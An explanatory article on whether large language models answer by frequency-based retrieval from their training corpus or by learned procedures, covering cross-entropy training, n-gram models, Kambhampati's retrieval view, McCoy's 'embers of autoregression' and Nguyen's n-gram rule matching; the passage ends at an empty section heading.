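# Whether large language models' outputs reflect frequency-based retrieval of patterns from training data

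## How next-token training ties a model's output to its corpus

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Repeating these steps produces answers, translations and computer code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models.

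A model acquires its abilities by training on a very large body of writing, in which some words, claims and kinds of problem appear far more often than others. People therefore disagree about how a model answers questions. Some think it is an approximate retriever that rebuilds common text from stored statistics, others think it computes the answer with procedures it has learned, and some take positions in between. They all assume the same training process, so this section starts there.

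### Tokens, corpus and weights

Models process text as tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words, while words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. For example, the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers becomes 27 tokens. A model's corpus, the text it trains on, consists mainly of web pages, along with more carefully chosen material such as Wikipedia and books.

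The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on a corpus of over 15 trillion tokens.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program feeds the network stretches of the corpus. At each position, the network uses the tokens so far (the context) to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually comes next would get a higher probability next time. Repeating this across the whole corpus produces a base model. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, and the network has no access to a copy of the corpus, so anything it retains from the corpus must be in the weights.

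### Why the loss is lowest at the corpus frequencies

"Higher probability another time" needs a measure, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss. Write $q(w \mid c)$ for the probability the model gives to token $w$ after context $c$. At a single position the loss is

$$-\log q(w_{\text{next}} \mid c)$$

where $w_{\text{next}}$ is the token the corpus actually has there. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 for that token costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69, and 0.01 costs 4.6. Training tries to bring down the average over all positions.

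The same context can occur many times with different tokens after it. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, therefore write the average as a sum over distinct contexts:

$$L = -\sum_c \pi(c) \sum_w p(w \mid c)\, \log q(w \mid c)$$

Here $\pi(c)$ is the share of positions at which context $c$ occurs, and $p(w \mid c)$ is the fraction of those occurrences followed by $w$. The frequency of a context determines how much errors on it count toward the total loss, and the frequencies of the tokens that follow it determine the target.

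That they are the target takes one line of algebra. For any one context,

$$-\sum_w p \log q \;=\; -\sum_w p \log p \;+\; \sum_w p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

The first term on the right depends only on the corpus. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when $q = p$. The loss is therefore lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the conditional frequencies in the corpus. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, give this as a well-known property of cross-entropy. They also warn that no real model fully reaches this minimum, because the optimisation, the data and the network's expressive power all have limits.

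### A worked example

In an invented corpus, the words "The capital of Australia is" occur 1,000 times, followed by Canberra 700 times, Sydney 250 times and Melbourne 50 times. If each city is one token and the context is just those five words, the ideal predictor gives the cities probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, for a loss of about 0.75. A model that gave Canberra 0.98 and split the rest evenly would name the correct capital more reliably, but its loss would be about 1.40, making it the worse model by the standard of pretraining.

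The output also depends on how the program picks a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Temperature adjusts the draw. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the program divides the network's raw scores by a number $\tau$ before converting them to probabilities. This is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling so that they add up to 1. At $\tau = 0.5$, squaring each probability gives 0.49, 0.0625 and 0.0025, and rescaling gives the last column below.

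| Continuation (invented counts) | Ideal probability | Greedy decoding | Sampling | Sampling at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (700) | 0.70 | 100% | 70% | 88% |
| Sydney (250) | 0.25 | never | 25% | 11% |
| Melbourne (50) | 0.05 | never | 5% | 0.5% |

The same weights can therefore make no errors or err three times in ten, depending on a setting outside the network. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes more generally between the distribution a model has learned and the particular samples people see. Lin also says that much of the blandness people attribute to models comes from how companies set them up.

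If the counts are swapped, so that Sydney follows 700 times and Canberra 250, the ideal predictor gives Sydney a probability of 0.70. Greedy decoding then returns Sydney every time. Plain sampling still returns Canberra a quarter of the time, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts that to 11%. Lowering the temperature reduced errors in the first corpus but makes them more frequent here, because it favours the most common continuation whether or not it is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list this among the ordinary sources of error under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", since large corpora contain many factual mistakes and base models may replicate them.

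The frequencies in the formula are conditional on the context, which for a real model is all the preceding text, often thousands of tokens. A model therefore need not favor the answer that is most common in the corpus overall. Suppose that most of the 250 Sydneys appear in quizzes about common mistakes, after the words "Many people wrongly believe that". A predictor that uses the earlier text can then give Canberra nearly all the probability in an encyclopedia article, and Sydney nearly all of it in the quiz. Both predictions match the corpus frequencies for their contexts. But the longer a context is, the less often it appears in the corpus, so simple counting becomes an inadequate account of prediction.

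### Why a table of counts cannot be the whole story

One kind of language model, the n-gram model, is a table of counts. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens or words. The model estimates how likely a word is to come next by dividing the number of times it follows the previous few words by the number of times those words occur. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, from a small corpus of spoken questions about restaurants, "want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, so the model gives "to" a probability of 0.66 after "want".

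A model that predicts words from counts of word sequences quickly runs short of occurrences to count. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, with a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows some 844 million two-word sequences and about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word ones, nearly all of which Shakespeare never wrote. After "It cannot be", a four-word model has only six continuations to choose from, and one of the sentences it generates is copied from *King John*. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the whole web is too small for reliable counts of entire sentences, because people keep writing new ones.

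The model also can't rely only on short contexts. Kalai and colleagues give the pair "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", where the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A model that conditions only on the previous two words has "out of" as its context in both cases, so if the two prompts are equally common, it gets at least half of its answers wrong. An n-gram long enough to include "She" or "He" would help, but the data it needs grows exponentially with *n*.

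Storage is a second obstacle. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a model with $k$ weights and a vocabulary of $\omega$ tokens can match arbitrary next-token distributions exactly for at most $k/(\omega - 1)$ contexts. For a model with 405 billion weights and a vocabulary of, say, 100,000 tokens, the limit is about four million contexts, while the corpus has 15 trillion tokens. The comparison is rough because real text is far from arbitrary, and a context that occurs only once needs just one token stored with it. Still, a model of that size has only one weight for every 37 tokens of its corpus, which is too few to store a full table.

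When a context is new or nearly new, a predictor has to draw on other contexts. N-gram models do this crudely. The simplest method, add-one smoothing, adds one to every count, so that an unseen phrase such as "ruby slippers" gets a little probability. In the restaurant corpus, this lowers the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26, because so much probability moves to sequences nobody would say.

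Neural networks draw on their training data more selectively, using contexts that resemble the current one. In a simple demonstration, Zhao and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most current models) on simplified stories with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 3,050 contexts, of which roughly 400 were distinct. They trained it until the loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest value the corpus allows. By then the network represented contexts with the same set of possible next tokens in nearly the same way, even where those tokens followed with different frequencies. A separate component of its scores encoded the frequencies. The average context in this toy corpus appeared seven or eight times, but most long contexts a real model processes appear in its training data once or never, so its predictions for them have to rely almost entirely on grouping similar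 contexts.

Lin writes that pretraining does not produce "a table of canned completions". People agree on this but dispute what makes a network treat two contexts as alike. The network may rely on shared words and phrasing, in which case its answers should lean towards whatever is common in similar-looking text. It may instead rely on something closer to the structure of the problem, and could then be right where no similar text exists.

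### Four kinds of frequency

"Frequency" can mean several things. Word frequency is how often a word occurs in the corpus. Co-occurrence frequency is how often two terms appear in the same document, or within a set distance of each other. Fact frequency is how often the corpus states a given fact, in whatever wording. Task frequency is how often it contains a kind of problem, such as translating a sentence or counting the letters in a word. The training loss depends directly only on which tokens follow each context. The four frequencies matter because they shape how often each token follows a given context, and because they affect what a network manages to learn.

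These kinds of frequency can favor different answers. Suppose the invented corpus contains "Sydney" 40,000 times and "Canberra" 9,000 times, and "Sydney" also appears near "Australia" far more often. "Canberra" can still be the most common word after "The capital of Australia is". A model that relied on word frequency or co-occurrence would answer Sydney, and one that relied on fact frequency would answer Canberra. Both could fairly count as "following frequency", so a finding about one kind doesn't carry over to the others.

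Kalai and colleagues proved a theorem that links a base model's errors to how often facts appear in its corpus. It covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing a thousand doesn't help predict the next. Einstein's birthday appears many times in corpora, and large models seldom get it wrong, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if every statement in the corpus is true. The theorem assumes a calibrated model, meaning roughly one whose probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, and Kalai and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training pushes base models towards calibration.

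### What later training changes

Few people use a base model directly, because it continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request may not be a reply. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity. Developers therefore add more stages of training.

After pretraining, instruction tuning applies the same cross-entropy loss to tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses, but only the responses count towards the loss. The target is still a set of conditional frequencies, but those of a small, hand-picked corpus. In preference alignment, the next stage, people or other models compare two responses, and training raises the probability of the preferred one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems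 that a program can check, often in mathematics, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Maximizing a reward has a different optimum from minimizing cross-entropy. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for answering Canberra and 0 for anything else. The average reward then equals the probability of Canberra, so it is highest when that probability is 1, whether the corpus had Canberra 700 times or 250. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated but the model was no longer so after reinforcement learning. Later training reduces some common misconceptions, but it can also encourage confident guessing, which is the best policy on a test that gives no marks for "I don't know".

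Reinforcement learning also changes the text that comes before the answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and arrived at 1. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data. If so, the frequency of letter-counting in the corpus can't explain the difference. Plausibly, each step R1 wrote made the next one easy to predict.

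All these stages adjust the same weights that pretraining set. Lin stresses that they change the pretrained model itself rather than adding a removable filter, so no pure record of the corpus remains. But the instruction data are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, and graded problems cover only some subjects. For an obscure fact that neither covers, the model's output probably still depends on how often, and in what contexts, the fact appeared in the original corpus.

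## Three accounts of what a model does when it answers

Researchers give three main accounts of how a network could answer without relying on a table of counts: approximate retrieval, computation biased towards probable text, and general procedures that also work on cases not in the corpus. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and reasoning models have shifted the debate since 2024.

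### Approximate retrieval

The best-known defender of the retrieval view is Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, the design of programs that find sequences of actions to reach a goal. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) calls language models "n-gram models on steroids" because both predict the next word from the preceding words, though a large language model takes in far more text. By this reckoning, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, is roughly a 3001-gram model.

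Kambhampati calls what such a model does "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model rebuilds a continuation word by word from probabilities, and the result may match a text in the corpus, mix several, or match none. Kambhampati thinks this explains both the creativity of chatbots and their hallucinations (fluent statements that are false). A system that can't guarantee an exact copy of a text will keep producing new ones, some of them good and some wrong. Showing that a model's answer appears nowhere in its corpus therefore doesn't refute this view.

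Kambhampati's main argument is about how models are trained and run. He defines reasoning as a principled procedure that can establish that its answer is correct. In planning, such a procedure usually requires search, in which the program tries sequences of actions and backs up when one fails. The work can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. Neither next-token training nor token-by-token generation requires search, so Kambhampati sees no reason to credit a model with reasoning when memory and pattern-finding would explain its correct answers.

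Correct answers to familiar questions are weak evidence of reasoning. Kambhampati gives the example of a job interviewer who asks why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear the question had to work it out, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and a language model has trained on more of these lists than any candidate could read.

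Kambhampati also separates knowing about plans from making them. A model can easily list what a wedding needs, because many texts do. Ordering the steps so that none undoes another is a different task. Kambhampati argues that many papers reporting planning abilities either tested problems where the steps don't interfere or left people to fix the interference. Someone who knows what a good plan looks like and keeps prompting until one appears is doing part of the planning.

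The case for retrieval also draws on how models check their own answers. For many problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one, so we might expect a system that works through problems to improve by reviewing its answers. In two studies from Kambhampati's laboratory, models did worse after checking themselves, because they rejected correct solutions and accepted wrong ones. This fits the retrieval account, under which there is no reason to expect checking an answer to be easier than producing one. But the studies date from 2023, before developers trained models to write out and revise long solutions.

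### Planning problems with disguised names

The best evidence for the retrieval view comes from Blocks World, a standard test in planning research in which a hand moves blocks one at a time into a required arrangement. GPT-4 solved about a third of these problems, more than GPT-3 did. Kambhampati's group then changed only the names in the problems to test whether GPT-4 had become better at planning or was retrieving from a larger corpus.

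In the disguised version, picking up a block is "attack", putting it down is "succumb", stacking it on another is "overcome" and taking it off is "feast". A block that sits on another "craves" it. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an attempt by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 at one such problem, where the goal is for object c to crave object a. After pages of text, R1 arrives at a plan: feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, overcome c from a. This means taking block d off c, putting d down, picking up c and placing it on a. Most people would see the solution to the plain version at once but struggle with the disguised one.

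Kambhampati and colleagues give these scores:

| Model | Solved with plain names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 97% | 42.6% |
| OpenAI o1-preview (reasoning model) | 97.8% | 52.8% |

Ordinary planning programs can still solve the problems when the names are disguised, because they don't use the names' meanings. GPT-4's sharp drop in performance is therefore good evidence that it wasn't running a general planning procedure on the structure of the problem.

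This result is weaker evidence for retrieval as such. The disguise replaces familiar wording with misleading words such as "attack" and "feast", which suggest continuations unrelated to blocks. That could also hurt a system with a general but imperfect procedure. Reasoning models can't have copied their solutions to the disguised problems word for word from texts about ordinary blocks, yet o1-preview still scored 45 percentage points lower when only the names changed. The disguised problems had also been public since 2023, so later models may have trained on them.

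Kambhampati argues that when models improve after training on planning problems, the training has turned planning into retrieval from memory, much as a person who drills a skill stops having to think about it. He describes this, in the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms, as moving a task from slow, deliberate "System 2" to quick, automatic "System 1". That may well be what happens, but it means a high score alone can't count against the retrieval view, because a model could have got it from a learned procedure or from memory. A better test is how far the success extends beyond the problems used in training.

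### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar view from linguistics. It argues that a language pairs forms, such as strings of words, with meanings, while a language model trains on the forms alone. The model has no intention to communicate and no picture of its reader's state of mind. Readers supply both, because people are used to picturing whoever wrote the words in front of them, even a stranger. The paper concludes that a language model stitches together word sequences from its training data "without any reference to meaning".

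Even if this is right about meaning, it doesn't settle how a model gets its answers. A pocket calculator has no communicative intent either, yet it follows a procedure. Bender, Gebru and colleagues make a claim about mechanism when they say that a model stitches text together "haphazardly". They support it with earlier language tests, in which models relied on accidental cues in the questions and failed once researchers removed them. Those results support the narrower conclusion that models of the time often took shortcuts.

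An online essay, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, objects that the definition describes a Markov chain, a system that picks each token from recorded transition frequencies, whereas a transformer learns internal representations that carry over to new text. A transformer with a fixed context length is technically also a Markov chain if its whole context counts as the current state, but the essay is right that a table of transitions couldn't do what a transformer does. A literal 3001-gram model couldn't either, so the word "steroids" in Kambhampati's phrase stands for everything interesting about the model. Lin adds that "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad critique of scale, data and synthetic text, and became a general theory of language models only when people detached it from that critique.

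### What the critics say about reasoning models

Reasoning models were the obvious challenge to these views, but Bender seems not to have changed position. Bender's list of public writing, *Media*, includes a March 2026 article with Alex Hanna whose Italian title translates roughly as "Statistical imitation: why ChatGPT seems intelligent without really being so".

Kambhampati and colleagues, who discuss the new models in more detail, accept that writing out intermediate text improves accuracy but deny that the text is a record of reasoning. The reinforcement learning used to train these models typically relies on a program that checks only the answer, not the intermediate text. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this training as compiling the checker's results into the weights.

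They back this up with small transformers that they trained to find paths through mazes. The training text for each maze included a log of the steps that A\*, a standard search algorithm, took to solve it. For some models, the group paired each maze with the log from a different maze. These models did about as well as those trained on correct logs, and sometimes better. In another test, the group gave a model trained on complicated mazes some mazes with no obstacles, which A\* can solve with almost no searching. The model often produced extremely long logs and then failed, so a long output doesn't show that a model is adapting its effort to the problem.

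This is good evidence against reading intermediate text as an explanation, but weaker evidence about retrieval. If a model can reach the right path after writing an irrelevant log, it may be finding the path inside the network, and it could be doing so by computation rather than retrieval. The maze experiments also used small, specialised models, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial ones.

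By July 2026 Kambhampati's position had softened a little. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he still describes reasoning models as doing approximate retrieval, but places this "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. The intermediate text adds material to the context that makes a correct continuation more probable, a bit like mumbling to jog one's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would.

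They also differ over a 2025 study by Apple researchers, who found that reasoning models broke down on larger versions of simple puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw the study as confirmation of what he has argued since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to fail outside it. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he reports that the models did no better when the prompt included the solution algorithm. Bubeck attributes the failures to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it.

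Marcus also quotes Kambhampati as saying that reasoning models learn "to approximate the unfolding of an algorithm over increasing inference lengths". This is a substantial concession, because a system that approximates the steps of an algorithm up to some length has learned at least part of a procedure. The remaining dispute is about how far and how reliably it can follow that procedure.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, defend a stricter version of the critics' view. They focus on abduction, inference from evidence to a likely explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. They argue that a model produces plausible explanations from learned associations but cannot test them unless another system provides a way to. They think asking a model to reason step by step helps because written-out steps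 tend to accompany correct solutions in the training data. They also point out that a model trained only on astrology would give astrological answers. That is surely true, but it shows only that content depends on the corpus, which nobody disputes. A person who had read nothing but astrology would also give astrological answers, and might reason impeccably from those bad premises.

### Computation shaped by probability

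In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ask what problem a language model was trained to solve and how that problem should have shaped its behavior. They set aside the question of whether the model reasons.

The approach comes from cognitive science. David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the steps it takes to solve it, and called the study of the problem the computational level. John Anderson proposed describing a problem by the system's goal, its environment and its computational limits. Biologists reason in a similar way. A bird species that depends heavily on digging up seeds it buried months earlier should have a better memory for places than a related species that doesn't. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, do better than scrub jays on tests of spatial memory.

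The method is most useful when a system is doing something it didn't develop to do. People evolved a taste for fatty food when it was scarce, and the taste persists now that it is plentiful. For a language model, the goal is next-token prediction, the environment is internet text and the limits are those of a transformer. McCoy and colleagues argue that someone who gives such a model a mathematics problem should think of the model as a next-word prediction system being used to do mathematics.

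"Embers of Autoregression" derives three predictions. A model should do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity, better when the correct answer is probable text, and, to a lesser extent, better when the input is probable text. These effects should appear even when probability is irrelevant to the correct answer. For example, multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 is in principle no easier than multiplying it by 7/5 and adding 31, but the first calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common on the internet.

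The prediction about tasks is simple: more examples in the corpus give the network more practice. The one about answers takes a short argument from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of an output given an input to two other quantities:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the input fits a proposed answer. The second is the answer's probability as a piece of text, regardless of the question. In a task with exactly one correct answer, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so the second should make no difference. But a neural network seldom assigns a probability of exactly zero, and as long as some wrong answers keep a nonzero probability, answers that are more probable as text have an advantage.

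In an example from McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 counts 30 letters in a list of 29, and the number 30 is much more common in text than 29. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fit is 0.7 for 29 and 0.3 for 30, and that 30 is three times as common. Multiplying fit by frequency gives 0.7 for 29 and 0.9 for 30, so 30 gets 56% of the probability. If the model counts better and the fit becomes 0.9 and 0.1, the products are 0.9 and 0.3, and 29 gets 75%. Frequency should therefore matter less as a model improves at a task, and stop mattering only when the fit is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other.

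The argument also explains why the rarity of the input should matter less than the rarity of the answer. A rare input lowers accuracy only if the task requires something the model learned from that particular input, whereas a rare answer is at a disadvantage whenever the model is at all uncertain. The main predictions held for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in experiments with ciphers and reversed word sequences.

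McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. They expect a network to behave much as if it worked out the two factors and multiplied them, but they don't suppose that it actually does. They also concede that explaining a system by its purpose can mislead, as it sometimes has in biology.

One of their simplifications was to analyse only next-word prediction and leave later training for future work, arguing that pretraining takes much longer and probably matters more. This is now dated, because reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers has become a standard part of building reasoning models. By the method's own logic, that training should also affect how a model behaves, and a model trained to get mathematics right should be less likely to give a common but wrong number.

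### Learned procedures

The argument that models learn procedures starts from the same training objective as Kambhampati's argument but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In much of the corpus, the next token depends on something that can be worked out, such as the total at the bottom of a bill, the output of a program or the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story. A predictor that could work these things out would have a lower loss than one that couldn't.

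Multiplication shows why learning a method works better than memorising answers. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. A network that stored each product separately would use a lot of its capacity and still fail on any pair missing from the corpus, whereas a method for multiplying covers them all. Since a large model has far fewer weights than its corpus has tokens, training should favour methods that work in many contexts, and a method that works on thousands of seen cases will often work on unseen ones.

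Lin defends a moderate version of this view. He accepts that current models are next-token predictors, but denies that this fully describes what they can do. He thinks they recombine patterns learned from many sources, generalise systematically within limited domains and reason in several steps. He calls this functional understanding, which is roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks. He doesn't think that models have beliefs, intentions or experiences.

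Lin also disputes the claim that models return "the average of the internet". A model learns a whole distribution that depends on the context and includes rare patterns, so there is no single average to return. Systems built around learned models have also gone well beyond common human practice. FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that scores its proposals, found new mathematical constructions. AlphaEvolve, which works similarly, matched the best known solutions to most of the 67 mathematical problems it tackled and improved on several. AlphaGo, which is not a language model, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that almost no professional would have considered.

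This rules out the averaging account, but it is much weaker evidence against approximate retrieval, since a model that retrieves rare text is still retrieving. In each of these examples, something outside the network judged the candidates, and Lin says the novelty came from the guided search, not from the model alone. Kambhampati recommends the same arrangement, in which a model proposes ideas and a reliable program checks them. Lin's other figures also don't show how a model answers unaided. GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44, which is a strong argument for giving models tools.

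New results from a model working alone are stronger evidence. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. In Quanta Magazine, Bubeck dismisses the idea that it relied on proof-checking software. Kambhampati is impressed by the result and disputes only the explanation. Even if the model stitched together familiar steps, as he could argue, human mathematicians often do the same, and retrieval that produces new proofs is getting hard to distinguish from reasoning.

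The weak point of this account is the inference that a network has learned a procedure because the procedure would help. Many shortcuts also reduce the loss. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, found that reasoning models could do very well on analogy-like visual puzzles by using surface features. A network might multiply small numbers properly but estimate large ones, or follow an algorithm for twenty steps and then deviate from it. Whether a network that makes such errors has learned the procedure is partly a matter of definition.

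### Does the training objective fix the mechanism?

Each of these arguments reasons from next-token training to what a model does, but the training objective doesn't determine that. Suppose the corpus contains "17 × 24 = 408", and two networks both give "408" a probability of 0.99, one because it has stored the answer and the other because it multiplies. Their loss on that token is identical. If the corpus doesn't contain "17 × 26 =", the networks will differ on it, but the training loss doesn't measure that difference. Which kind of network training produces depends on the architecture, the number of weights, the variety of the corpus and the path the optimisation takes.

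This undercuts the first half of Kambhampati's argument. The training objective specifies neither reasoning nor grammar, yet models learned grammar, because training can encode in the weights anything that lowers the loss.

The half about operation is stronger. A transformer does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, however hard the problem. If a problem needs a search that grows exponentially with its size, training can't enable the network to complete that search before its next token. This limit still leaves room for learned procedures on easier tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting a short list. Intermediate text also loosens the limit because each extra token adds computation, although the maze experiments suggest that a model may not use the extra computation well.

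The claims of McCoy and colleagues are easier to defend because they concern behaviour and leave the mechanism open, but this also makes their predictions compatible with several mechanisms. A model that retrieved answers would do better on common tasks, and so would one that calculated imperfectly and had more training on those tasks. The training objective gives a reason to expect models to learn procedures, but it does not prove that they do. Determining which mechanism a model uses requires other evidence, such as circuit studies, which trace computations inside a network, and influence studies, which estimate how particular training documents affect an answer.

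### What each account predicts

The three accounts differ least on arbitrary facts such as birthdays. All three imply that models will get rarely stated facts wrong more often, so that result doesn't support one account over the others. Tasks with a computable answer separate the accounts better, especially when two versions of a task differ in how often they appear in training data but not in difficulty. Proponents have not stated all of the predictions below; some follow from their arguments.

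| Subject | Account | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Approximate retrieval | Recall rises with fact frequency, and rare facts come out as plausible mixtures | Reliable recall of facts that the corpus states only once or twice |
| Facts | Computation shaped by probability | Among equally frequent facts, those with more probable answers come out right more often | No effect of output probability once fact frequency is equal |
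| Facts | Learned procedures | Frequency decides arbitrary facts, but the model can derive facts that follow from others | Failure to derive a fact from others that the model recalls well |
| Misconceptions | Approximate retrieval | The model repeats an error that dominates similar text | Correct answers despite such text, without later training on the point |
| Misconceptions | Computation shaped by probability | Common errors win mainly where the model is uncertain | Common errors just as frequent where the model is otherwise confident |
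| Misconceptions | Learned procedures | The model distinguishes reliable text from unreliable and can give the less common, correct answer | Common errors that persist in contexts plainly calling for accuracy |
| Computable tasks | Approximate retrieval | Accuracy collapses when the wording changes and the structure doesn't | Steady accuracy under new names and at sizes beyond the training problems |
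| Computable tasks | Computation shaped by probability | Rare versions are harder than common ones, and the gap narrows as the model improves | No gap in a model that still makes errors |
| Computable tasks | Learned procedures | Accuracy follows the difficulty of the task, whatever its frequency | Large gaps between equally difficult versions |
| Internals | Approximate retrieval | Answers depend on associations tied to particular phrases or texts | Components that perform one operation on many unrelated inputs |
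| Internals | Computation shaped by probability | Little about mechanism, but some pull towards probable answers should be detectable | No such pull inside a model whose answers favour common text |
| Internals | Learned procedures | Reusable components carry out the steps of a method, including on new inputs | A separate stored answer for each familiar case |
| New results | Approximate retrieval | New combinations of known steps, dependable only with an outside checker | Long, correct and unfamiliar arguments from a model working alone, again and again |
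| New results | Computation shaped by probability | New results are possible, but harder where the correct steps are improbable text | No added difficulty when the correct steps are improbable |
| New results | Learned procedures | Correct results beyond the corpus, without an outside checker | Success only where the corpus contains a close precedent |

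## How closely outputs follow corpus counts

When a training corpus is public, researchers can count what it contains and check whether the model's outputs follow those counts. The companies behind the best-known chatbots keep their corpora private, so most of this work uses smaller, open models. In the simplest comparison, researchers check token by token whether the counts would have predicted the same token as the model.

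### Matching predictions with n-gram rules

For *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), Timothy Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a corpus of 480 million tokens of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. For each of the model's predictions, Nguyen looked for a simple count from the same stories that gave a similar prediction.

An ordinary n-gram model uses the last few tokens exactly as they stand. Nguyen's rules are looser. A rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. It then finds every place in the stories that fits the edited context and counts what came next:

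$$R_\alpha(t) = \frac{\#\{\alpha\, t\}}{\#\{\alpha\, *\}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the edited context, $t$ is a candidate for the next token and $*$ stands for any token. For the context "the tired dog", keeping all three words gives the counts after that exact phrase, and dropping "tired" gives the counts after "the dog". Replacing "tired" with a wildcard pools the counts after "the tired dog" with those after phrases such as "the brown dog" and "the furry dog", on the assumption that the adjective doesn't matter. There are several hundred such rules.

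Nguyen tested the rules on about 22,000 tokens from 100 stories that the model had not trained on. For each token, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether the rule and the model gave the highest probability to the same token.

| Rules available, using up to seven tokens | Same top choice as the model |
|---|---|
| One fixed rule: the longest recent run that occurs in the stories | 56.6% |
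| Recent runs of any length, best one picked each time | 65.5% |
| The same, with dropped tokens allowed | 71.0% |
| The same, with wildcards allowed too | 77.9% |

Agreement of 78% is high, given that the model correctly predicts the next token of a new story 69.6% of the time. But the figure overstates how well the rules match the model, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction, and among several hundred rules some will come close by luck. The fixed rule in the top row, which was not chosen this way, agrees with the model 57% of the time, so the other 21 points come from choosing rules afterwards.

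Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations. An explanation would let us predict which rule will fit a given context and why. After "Roxy loved to", for example, both the model and the best rule predicted "play", where the story had "climb". The rule had matched a full stop, any token, and then "loved to". That match doesn't show whether the network contains anything like the rule, because a network that reached "play" by a different route would get the same score.

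Nguyen also trained five copies of the model on the same stories in different orders. Where the copies agreed about the next token, some rule usually described their prediction well. The context's frequency in the stories was a much poorer guide to whether a rule would fit. That makes sense if a model can fall back on part of a context, since part of a rare context may be common. It also means that the frequency of an exact phrase will often reveal little about what a model does with it.

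Early in training, the model's predictions moved closer to rules of every length. Later, they moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer but kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven. These results come from children's stories, which are easy material, though Nguyen also ran supporting tests on Wikipedia. Nguyen thinks the best models clearly go well beyond such rules, because writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request takes more than matching tokens.

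### Counting runs of any length

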